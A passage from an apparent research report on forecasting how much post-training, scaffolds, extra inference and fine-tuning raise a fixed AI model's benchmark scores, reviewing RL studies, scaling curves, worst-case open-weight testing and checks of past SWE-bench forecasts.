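Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example answers. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a common version of the method, an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. If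 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems the model most needs to improve on.

Some recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its original behavior. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the ideal result of such training:

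new probability of y = original probability of y × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

R(y) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect answers earn 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The next table shows a new calculation for β = 0.1, where training multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

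| Chance of a correct answer before training | Ideal chance after training | Chance that a group of 16 attempts includes a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 0.002% |

In this example, training could make a one-in-a-thousand success routine, while a one-in-a-million success would stay rare. The model also has to produce a correct attempt before training can reward it, an obstacle shown in the last column. The exact numbers mean little because β = 0.1 is an arbitrary choice and several recent recipes drop the penalty.

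### Whether training creates new ability

A common view is that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* supports this view with OLMoE, an open model whose developers raised its average test score from 35 to 48 in the second version while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged. The main counterargument is that post-training teaches specific skills. In the OpenMathInstruct 2 project, for instance, mathematical performance improved with up to 14.3 million training examples. Interconnects replies that most of this gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves more. This is suggestive, but a model could also learn a new skill quickly.

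Giving the original model many attempts is a more direct test. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts, training didn't have to create the ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

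Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

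Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on the GSM8K benchmark and 5 of 6 from a 2024 mathematics competition. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that learning from a stronger teacher can extend what a model is able to solve, but that current reinforcement learning does not.

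Cai and colleagues reply with a method that helps the model with problems it usually fails to solve. In each of three rounds, they choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve within 256. A teacher writes solutions, the model trains on them, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what it has learned. Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. So a small amount of teaching can extend what a model can solve. But because the new ideas came from the teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion about distillation and doesn't refute their conclusion about reinforcement learning alone.

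*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge, using ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher. After Qwen3-14B was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, its pass@1 on BoxNet, a reasoning task that it had almost always failed, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems moved pass@1024 on the CodeContests benchmark in opposite directions.

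Cheng and colleagues also had each model answer 240 questions 16 times each and compared the strategies used. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Their theory explains the results without any new strategies. Training on one set of problems makes the strategies that work there more common and the others rarer. On a different task, this can make a rare but effective strategy more common, or make the only effective strategy rarer.

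Li and Liu propose a criterion for distinguishing training that elicits a capability from training that creates one. A model's "accessible support" is the set of behaviors it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes a behavior in this set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can each do either. For example, reinforcement learning that only makes rare successes more common elicits a capability, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may create one.

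Long tasks are the hardest to classify. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each right 10% of the time, the model succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. Ordinary sampling will almost never find that success, but a program that checks every step could let the model learn the steps one at a time. Li and Liu say that search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps enable models to succeed at such tasks, and that reinforcement learning alone does not.

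The criterion is useful, but its result depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The original model failed to solve some BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts, but it might have solved them in 100,000. In that case, the gain would count as creation under the smaller limit and elicitation under the larger one. Li and Liu accept this and offer no single way to measure accessible support. A forecaster therefore has to state the number of attempts, and can then mostly ignore whether the gain is called creation or elicitation.

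### Forecasting from the original model

If training mainly elicits abilities a model already has, testers can estimate the possible gain before training the model. The share of problems the original model solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k at a large k) is a rough ceiling on the share a trained model could solve in one attempt. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement-learning algorithms and found that the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. The algorithms differed from each other by only about a point. Better training methods could therefore improve these models a lot without adding any new ability.

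If training creates ability, this ceiling is too low. On BoxNet, the ceiling was the original model's pass@1024 of 34%. The trained model solved 9.9% with a single attempt and 51% with 1,024, so the ceiling held for an actor who gets one attempt but not for one who gets 1,024.

Distillation also complicates forecasting because the ceiling rises whenever a better teacher appears. Forecasting an old open-weight model's gains then requires forecasting which models could teach it, just as a forecast for scaffolds has to consider which models could write them. For tasks with checkable answers, a forecaster can reasonably make two estimates. The first uses the original model's pass@k and assumes no outside help. The second comes from fine-tuning the model on solutions from the strongest teacher available.

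Most outside testers start with a released model that has already been through reinforcement learning, which may have made some of its rarer abilities harder to find. If the developer also publishes the base model, testers should sample from both.

### A boundary fitted to 7,000 models

Sampling shows what one model might gain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, estimates what post-training has achieved across a whole population: about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and a further 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. For each benchmark, its curve for the score that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed has this form:

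q(C) = y₀ + L × sigmoid(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the compute used to pre-train the base model, and sigmoid(t) is 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The curve starts near y₀ and levels off near y₀ + L. It can't fall as compute grows because b can't be negative.

An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores, so the researchers used the pinball loss instead. If a model scores y and the curve predicts q, then:

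loss = 0.98 × (y − q) if y is above the curve

loss = 0.02 × (q − y) if y is below it

The fit penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

The highest score at each level of compute would have been a poor alternative because it tends to rise just from people submitting more models, and it can depend on one suspicious result. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH, while the next-best version scored 8%. The researchers suspect that such isolated scores can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked answers, though they didn't investigate this one. Leaving out the top 2% makes sense for a developer planning a budget, but is less suitable for a safety forecast, where a single exceptional model could matter more than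 the other 98%.

The tests over time, mentioned in the second section, used leaderboard models from four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. This gave three comparisons of consecutive periods. The four benchmarks with a coverage error within 2 percentage points were BBH and MUSR, which mostly test reasoning, GPQA, which tests science, and MMLU-Pro, which tests professional knowledge. The curve was too low on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. On IFEval, this happened mainly in the earliest comparison.

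Even an error of 2 percentage points can matter. If 96% of new models fall under the curve instead of 98%, twice as many as expected lie above it. The tests also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that the curve can stay valid for a few months, but not that it can predict the scores of models larger than any in the data.

The researchers later tested models released up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. They looked separately at models built on base models from families already in the data, which are the study's closest equivalent to an old model with new enhancements. The old curves generally remained above the best new scores, and the main exceptions were on MATH.

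The gap between a base model's score and the curve of attainable scores indicates how much post-training can add. It is small on MMLU-Pro and large on MATH and IFEval. In a separate estimate based on model size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH between the start and end of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better base models account for part of both increases.

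Knowledge therefore seems to depend more on the scale of pre-training, and compute forecasts it fairly well. Mathematical reasoning depends more on post-training methods, which have changed quickly. Dangerous tasks may need both knowledge and reasoning, so a forecaster would have to fit a curve to tests of those tasks themselves. By choosing which models to test, the researchers came close to the curve fitted to all of them with about 20% of the testing budget.

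### Predicting the end of a long training run

Curves can also predict the result of a single reinforcement-learning run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such runs. They describe progress with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of training compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has achieved 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

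To make a forecast, the researchers trained for part of the planned time and measured the success rate every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted a curve to the results, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because these didn't fit the pattern, then continued the run to check the forecast. The last column below is a new calculation.

| Run | Fitted on data up to | Checked up to | Extrapolation |
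|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times |
| Repeated runs and variants of the recipe | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |

The later results closely followed the predictions. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other. This is good evidence that forecasters can predict the results of doubling or tripling training compute, at least with a stable recipe.

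Changing the recipe can move the ceiling much further. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model write longer answers during training slowed early progress but raised the final score, so a recipe that scores higher in a short run can score lower in a long one. The curve predicts the gain from a larger budget but not from new methods.

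The curves also describe success on problems like those used in training. When training used small batches of problems, scores on other benchmarks stopped rising early while the score on the held-out problems kept improving. Cheng and colleagues later tested curves of this kind and found that their reliability varied with the mix of training data and the subject of the test. In their experiments, Qwen and Gemma models trained on the same mathematics problems both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A smooth curve for mathematics therefore helps little in predicting how the same training affects performance in, say, biology.

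### Fine-tuning as a preview of larger models

Fine-tuning can also show what later models will do without it. Some skills seem to emerge suddenly. Small models do no better than chance, and scores rise only once models pass a certain size, so the rise can't be predicted from the small models' scores. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on the task makes the skill appear in weaker models.

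They used this to predict when a model will manage a task with only a few examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data and fitted a function, which they called an "emergence law", that describes how the point of emergence moves as the amount of data changes. They tested it on four benchmarks where larger open models had already acquired the skill, so they could check the predictions. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models with up to four times the training compute would have the skill.

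A fourfold increase in compute gives fairly short warning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take about ten months. The warning could be longer in practice, since many leading models used much less compute than the largest runs.

*Prescriptive Scaling* gives some support to the underlying idea at a larger scale, since the best post-trained scores follow compute more steadily than base models' scores do. The paper also cites a caution from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on the tested task can make scores look more predictable but distorts comparisons over time, because newer models have often had more of that training.

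The method is also useful for forecasting overhang. If a small amount of fine-tuning already produces a dangerous skill, anyone with the weights could obtain that skill now. The result then measures what the present model can do, as well as giving early warning about the next one.

### What developers and outsiders pay

Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, which was about right for developers until late 2024. According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training.

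The first increases in post-training added little to total training compute. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises the total by only about 2%. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute was then at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million without losing performance. The saving varies between benchmarks, and these figures leave out the cost of experiments.

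Developers then quickly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar rise between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI quotes one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it after that would double total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that the growth could last little more than another year, and noted that the need to build enough training environments was already slowing it.

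A developer who spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training far exceeds the 10% limit that Lifland and colleagues set for an enhancement. That developer is in effect making a new model, so an overhang forecast shouldn't include the gain.

Outsiders usually want to improve a model in one subject, which costs much less than general post-training. Cai and colleagues needed only 20 taught problems per round, followed by reinforcement learning, for models with about 8 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning adds to the cost even at a modest scale. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, which required the model to generate about 1.6 million answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. Each answer costs more to generate with a larger model.

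Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $200,000, which a small company could afford. Failed experiments, training problems and skilled staff would add to the cost. Outsiders may still be able to improve an open model cheaply in one area, even though developers' post-training has become expensive.

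### The worst case for open weights

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

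Testing a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model is better than testing only the released model, because it includes gains that outsiders could also get by fine-tuning. OpenAI had more expertise and equipment than most outsiders, so its result may be higher than a typical attacker could reach. The result may still be below the true worst case, because one team tried a limited number of recipes, and Khatri and colleagues found that a small technical change can move the ceiling by 9 points. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that allowed the release.

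Wallace and colleagues produced a nowcast, an estimate of the worst case as of August 2025. The weights are still public, and training methods and the models available as teachers have kept improving since then. To find out how quickly the worst case is growing, someone would have to repeat their work on the same weights at regular intervals.

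## Combining the gains into an estimate for today and a forecast

A tester who knows how much extra inference, a better scaffold and fine-tuning each raise a model's score may still not know how much they raise it together. Two methods often fix the same failures. For example, a compiler and a reviewing model may both catch an agent's code that doesn't run, but the second catch doesn't raise the score further. Other methods depend on each other. A large token budget, for instance, does little for an agent whose scaffold discards its notes. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a method that adds 20 points to a weak model's score can't add 20 points for a model that already scores 85%.

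### Adding gains in log-odds

Forecasters can deal with the ceiling by converting scores to log-odds before adding anything. For a score p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Gundlach and colleagues used a log-odds scale for their scaffold data because a rise from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in ability than a one-point rise in the middle of the range. On this scale, a score of 30% is −0.85, 50% is 0 and 95% is 2.9.

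Suppose a model scores 30%. Separate tests show that a better scaffold adds 0.8 to its log-odds, a larger budget adds 0.6 and fine-tuning adds 0.7. The combined score depends on how many of the same failures these methods repair:

| Assumption | Total gain in log-odds | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and fine-tuning add nothing to the scaffold's gain | 0.8 | 49% |
| Budget and fine-tuning count for half | 1.45 | 65% |
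| All three gains are independent | 2.1 | 78% |

Adding the gains in percentage points would give 79%, almost the same as the last row. But if the model starts at 70%, the same three gains are worth 14, 11 and 12 points separately, and adding them gives an impossible 107%. Adding them in log-odds gives 95%. Converting to log-odds only keeps the total below 100%, and experiments have to determine which of the three rows to use.

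### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment runs one fixed model with every combination of the enhancements. Three enhancements that are each on or off need eight runs of the benchmark. The interaction between enhancements A and B is:

interaction = gain from both − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

A negative result means that they overlap, and a positive one means that they help each other.

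Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment of this kind in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*. They asked GPT-5.2 to translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and a judging model found that it meant the same as the original. GPT-5.2 could use a compiler that reported errors, a search tool for definitions, and a small fine-tuned model that supplied a first draft.

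| Other tools | Faithful without the compiler | Faithful with the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33.0% | 62.0% |
| Drafts | 24.5% | 58.75% |
| Search and drafts | 36.0% | 60.5% |

Averaged over runs with and without drafts, search added 12.4 points when the agent had no compiler and 1.2 points when it had one. Adding the three separate gains in log-odds would predict 81% with all the tools, far above the actual 60.5%. Some overlap is expected, because the compiler's error messages contain much of what the search tool can look up. Search still reduced trial and error, with almost 30% fewer calls to the compiler. Part of the compiler's gain comes from extra inference, because the run without tools was a single answer while the full agent could take up to 24 steps.

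How much gains overlap can depend on the model. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, tried two additions to a scaffold separately and together. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the gains roughly added up. With more capable models, either addition alone raised the success rate from almost zero to about 55–60%, and adding the other helped little. The paper suggests that the remaining tasks were too hard.

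The gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds can also depend on each other. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions. The original model scored 55.0%. A scaffold that directed its reasoning raised this to 58.5%, and fine-tuning alone left it at 55.0%. With both, the score was 72.7%. A tester who added the two separate gains would have predicted 58.5%, about 14 points too low. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to follow the scaffold, a skill that would not help without a scaffold. This is a single small model, but it shows that assuming the gains are independent does not give safety testers a worst-case estimate.

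Some parts of a scaffold lower performance. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five. On grade-school mathematics, the best combination had three parts and scored 43%, compared with 24% for all five. Adding reflection to tools hurt the small Llama model on HotpotQA but helped a 70-billion-parameter one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice made almost no difference.

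Liu also found that a formula with one fixed effect for each part predicted left-out combinations better than a formula with extra terms for every pair. This may not hold generally. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, so the single large effect of tools probably explains much of the fit. The formula with pair terms also has 16 parameters, so it is likely to overfit with only 32 results.

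An overhang estimate needs experiments that vary inference, scaffold and fine-tuning together, and none of these did. The effects of inference and scaffolds are especially hard to separate. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), asking the coding agent Codex to stop and report its difficulties raised its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but also made it use more tokens. The extra tokens may have caused the improvement, or the agent may have used more tokens because it reached later levels. Testing every scaffold at the same token budgets, set in advance, would make the two effects easier to separate.

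Such an experiment needs many tasks. For scores near 50%, an interaction measured on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ±0.8 in log-odds, as large as the scaffold's gain in the example above. With 400 tasks, the margin is about ±0.4. These margins assume independent runs, and using the same tasks for every combination should narrow them somewhat.

### Estimating the gap today

Until someone runs that experiment for the model in question, a nowcast has to combine incomplete results. A reasonable procedure is:

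1. Fix the actor's budget, time and access. An example is a team with $10,000, three months and a copy of the weights.
2. Collect the best results for exactly that model on the chosen tasks. Record the scaffold, tokens and number of attempts behind each result, and whether the agent could check its answers. Leave out results that this actor could not afford or reproduce.
3. Rerun the best set-up on new tasks to remove the effect of luck, then treat its score as a lower bound. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) acknowledges that the institute's own tests may generally underestimate the ceiling of capabilities.
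4. Correct for the effort spent. If the best run used a tenth of the actor's token budget, extend the curve of score against budget. If testers tried three scaffolds and the actor could try 100, allow for the better result that a wider search would find. If nobody fine-tuned the model, borrow the gain from a similar one and give it a wide margin.
5. Combine the corrections in log-odds under several assumptions about overlap, and report a range.

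In the example, suppose the best published result is the 49% reached with the better scaffold. Nobody has tried adding the larger budget or fine-tuning to it, though the actor could afford both. The estimate then ranges from 49% to 78%, with a central value of 65% if the untested gains count for half. Measured from the tester's 30%, the nowcast is a gain of 35 points, with a range of 19 to 48. The true gain could exceed that range, because the methods might work better together, as they did in *Humains-Junior*.

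The factor of one half is a placeholder. In the Lean experiment's runs without drafts, the log-odds gain from search was only about 5% as large once the agent had a compiler. An evaluator without data on overlap should show the whole range, since a single central figure would hide the largest source of uncertainty.

### Extending the estimate to a later date

A forecast for the same model starts from the estimate for today, because starting from the original test score would count gains already available today as future progress. The forecaster then adds the effect of falling prices, using the measured curve of score against budget, and the effect of methods not yet invented.

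Suppose that, over a year, cheaper computation adds 0.3 to the log-odds and new methods add 0.4, with a plausible range of 0 to 1 for the new methods. The model would then go from today's central estimate of 65% to a forecast of 79%, a gain of about 14 points.

The uncertainty in today's estimate carries over to the forecast. Taking the low value at every step gives 56%, and taking the high value gives 93%. The steps are unlikely to all err in the same direction, so a simulation that draws each value at random would give a narrower range. It would also give the probability that the model passes a given threshold. The draws should be correlated where one cause affects several gains. For example, better coding models could both write scaffolds and produce training data for an older model.

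The 0.4 is the least well-supported number in this calculation. The best source for it would be a record of how much people improved a fixed model in each past year. The 2024 aggregation formula was meant to reconstruct such a record from published gains, but it depended on an unmeasured constant for how much those gains overlap. A forecaster could instead extrapolate benchmark scores directly, a method that researchers have tested on past data.

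### Six ways to predict a benchmark score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the score of the best available agent at a future date. They compared six methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or its pre-training compute. Some methods predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict a measure of general ability and convert that into a score.

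They tried two measures of general ability. PC-1 is a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The two-step methods use a straight line followed by an S-shaped curve:

ability = c × input + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ability + b))

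The researchers fitted the line only to models that were the best of their time, and the curve to all models. They then backtested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

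| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicted well because it reflects both growing compute and better training methods. PC-1 had the smallest error, but it requires scores on many benchmarks, and developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to predict benchmark scores. The backtest gives limited support for long forecasts because there were few leading models in each group and some test periods lasted only two months.

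They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For the low level, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench's hacking challenges. Their plain scaffold had a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high level, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Scaffolds made a large difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

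For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, though the paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. On Cybench, the low- and high-elicitation forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because few people had worked on scaffolds for that benchmark. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they had only METR's scores with little elicitation and forecast 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

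### How the forecasts turned out

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for high elicitation was much better than the one for low elicitation:

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score with low elicitation, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5, February 2026) |
| Score with high elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |
| 90% with low elicitation | January 2028 | By September 2026 (Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%) |
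| 90% with high elicitation | March 2026 (95% interval: October 2025 to September 2027) | Spring 2026 (Claude Mythos at 93.9%) |

The 76.8% comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), which reports on a run by the benchmark's maintainers. According to the SWE-bench website, their scaffold is a simple loop with only a command line, so it is even plainer than the one in the forecast. Vals AI used the same scaffold for Claude Opus 5's 97.0%. Anthropic reported the 80.9%, and the directory There's An AI For That lists it with its date. The 93.9% for Mythos comes from a list by Steel.dev, which warns against close comparisons between set-ups.

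Pimpale and colleagues cautioned that they had not accounted for the new ways of using inference compute. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), adds that some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative. The low-elicitation estimates were. Most of the 17 models did not reason at length before acting, while many models of early 2026 do so by default, so released models now include some of what testers once had to add through elicitation. For high elicitation, the January forecast was about 6 points too high, but its predicted date for reaching 90% was close.

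Flaws in the benchmark make these comparisons less certain. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, concludes that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated because models have seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 84%. It could pass some of them if its solutions happened to match what the tests check for, but scores of 94% or 97% raise the suspicion that it has memorized the answers.

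Faulty tests may therefore have held the January result below the forecast, and contamination may have helped later models exceed 90%. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole 23-point miss for low elicitation. Passing the tests is also a lenient standard. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers from three of the twelve software projects to review solutions, and they would not have merged many of those that passed.

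The Cybench forecast seems to have been too cautious as well. In 2026, GPT-5.5 solved about 94% of the challenges in the dollar-limited tests described in the section on inference. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 90% around December 2026 with high elicitation and June 2027 with low elicitation. The tests used later models and a different set-up, so they aren't a direct check on the January figures.

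The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge. Checking the 0.73 fairly would require running METR's original set-up, with little elicitation, on the models of January 2026. The forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, but its 95% interval runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would be compatible with it.

### Old models with new methods

In the grid from the first section, the forecast for low elicitation describes a new model with old enhancements, and the forecast for high elicitation describes a new model with new ones. The gap between them, 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, is therefore in the right-hand column. It is not a forecast of the overhang of a 2024 model, which is in the left-hand column.

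That left-hand column appears to be almost unmeasured. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the benchmark and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, but the changelog doesn't give the size of the gain, and Epoch AI made all three changes at once. Neither *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* nor the scaffold studies described earlier followed one old model over the years.

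Measuring the gain directly would be fairly simple. Pimpale and colleagues recorded a score of 16.4% on SWE-bench Verified for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, in their plain scaffold. Someone could run the same weights with the best scaffold of each later year, first with the original token budget and then with as many tokens as the same money buys now. Contamination would matter less than in comparisons between models, because any answers stored in the weights would be there in every run. Fine-tuning would need a separate series of runs, with checks that the new training data doesn't contain the test problems.

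A result for one model would not give a rate that applies to every model. Llama 3.1 may be too weak to use a modern scaffold well, while a stronger model from the same year might improve a lot. Testing even five or six models on three kinds of task would give forecasters a basis for the 0.4 assumed in the earlier example.

### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

Without that measurement, researchers disagree about the trend. One argument for a large and perhaps growing overhang is that developers replace models before anyone has explored them thoroughly. A base model stays in use for a little under a year, and a flagship version for only a few months. It makes little commercial sense to keep improving an old model when a better or cheaper one is available. The tasks people care about also change. Much of the effort went into chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and much has gone into coding agents since.

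By this account, the last language models that researchers explored fully were probably those of the BERT family, released in 2018. Thousands of people spent years adapting them to different tasks. Nobody has done the same for a recent model, so nobody can put a firm upper limit on what it could do. For example, most people would doubt that today's best models could automate 95% of AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years, using a tenth of the original training compute, but no experiment rules it out.

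Extrapolation and a serious elicitation effort could still narrow the possibilities, but the extrapolation would need data on fixed models, and that data is missing.

The argument for a stable or shrinking overhang, given in the first section, is that developers have already drawn out the easily accessible abilities through reinforcement learning. Performance on the tasks used in that training may also give a rough upper limit for performance on other tasks. If a model can do a week's worth of programming but not a week's worth of office work, a cautious tester could assume that better elicitation would let it do both. The tester must judge which tasks are equally difficult, and the estimate covers only gains from methods like those already in use.

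The published results favour the second view for popular coding tests. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 29 points on SWE-bench Verified from the best public scaffold. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with the plain scaffold and about 4 points more, 80.9%, in Anthropic's own tests. The ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the smaller gap, which also fell in log-odds, from 1.2 to 0.25. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on the results site Wizwand, lists three scaffolds with which Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79%. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% to 76%.

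AISI saw a similar pattern when it compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the best agent available at the same time. The advantage of the better scaffold peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, and later results showed signs of the gap narrowing. AISI warns that this may be because the benchmark has become too easy, or because scaffold developers have not caught up with the newest models.

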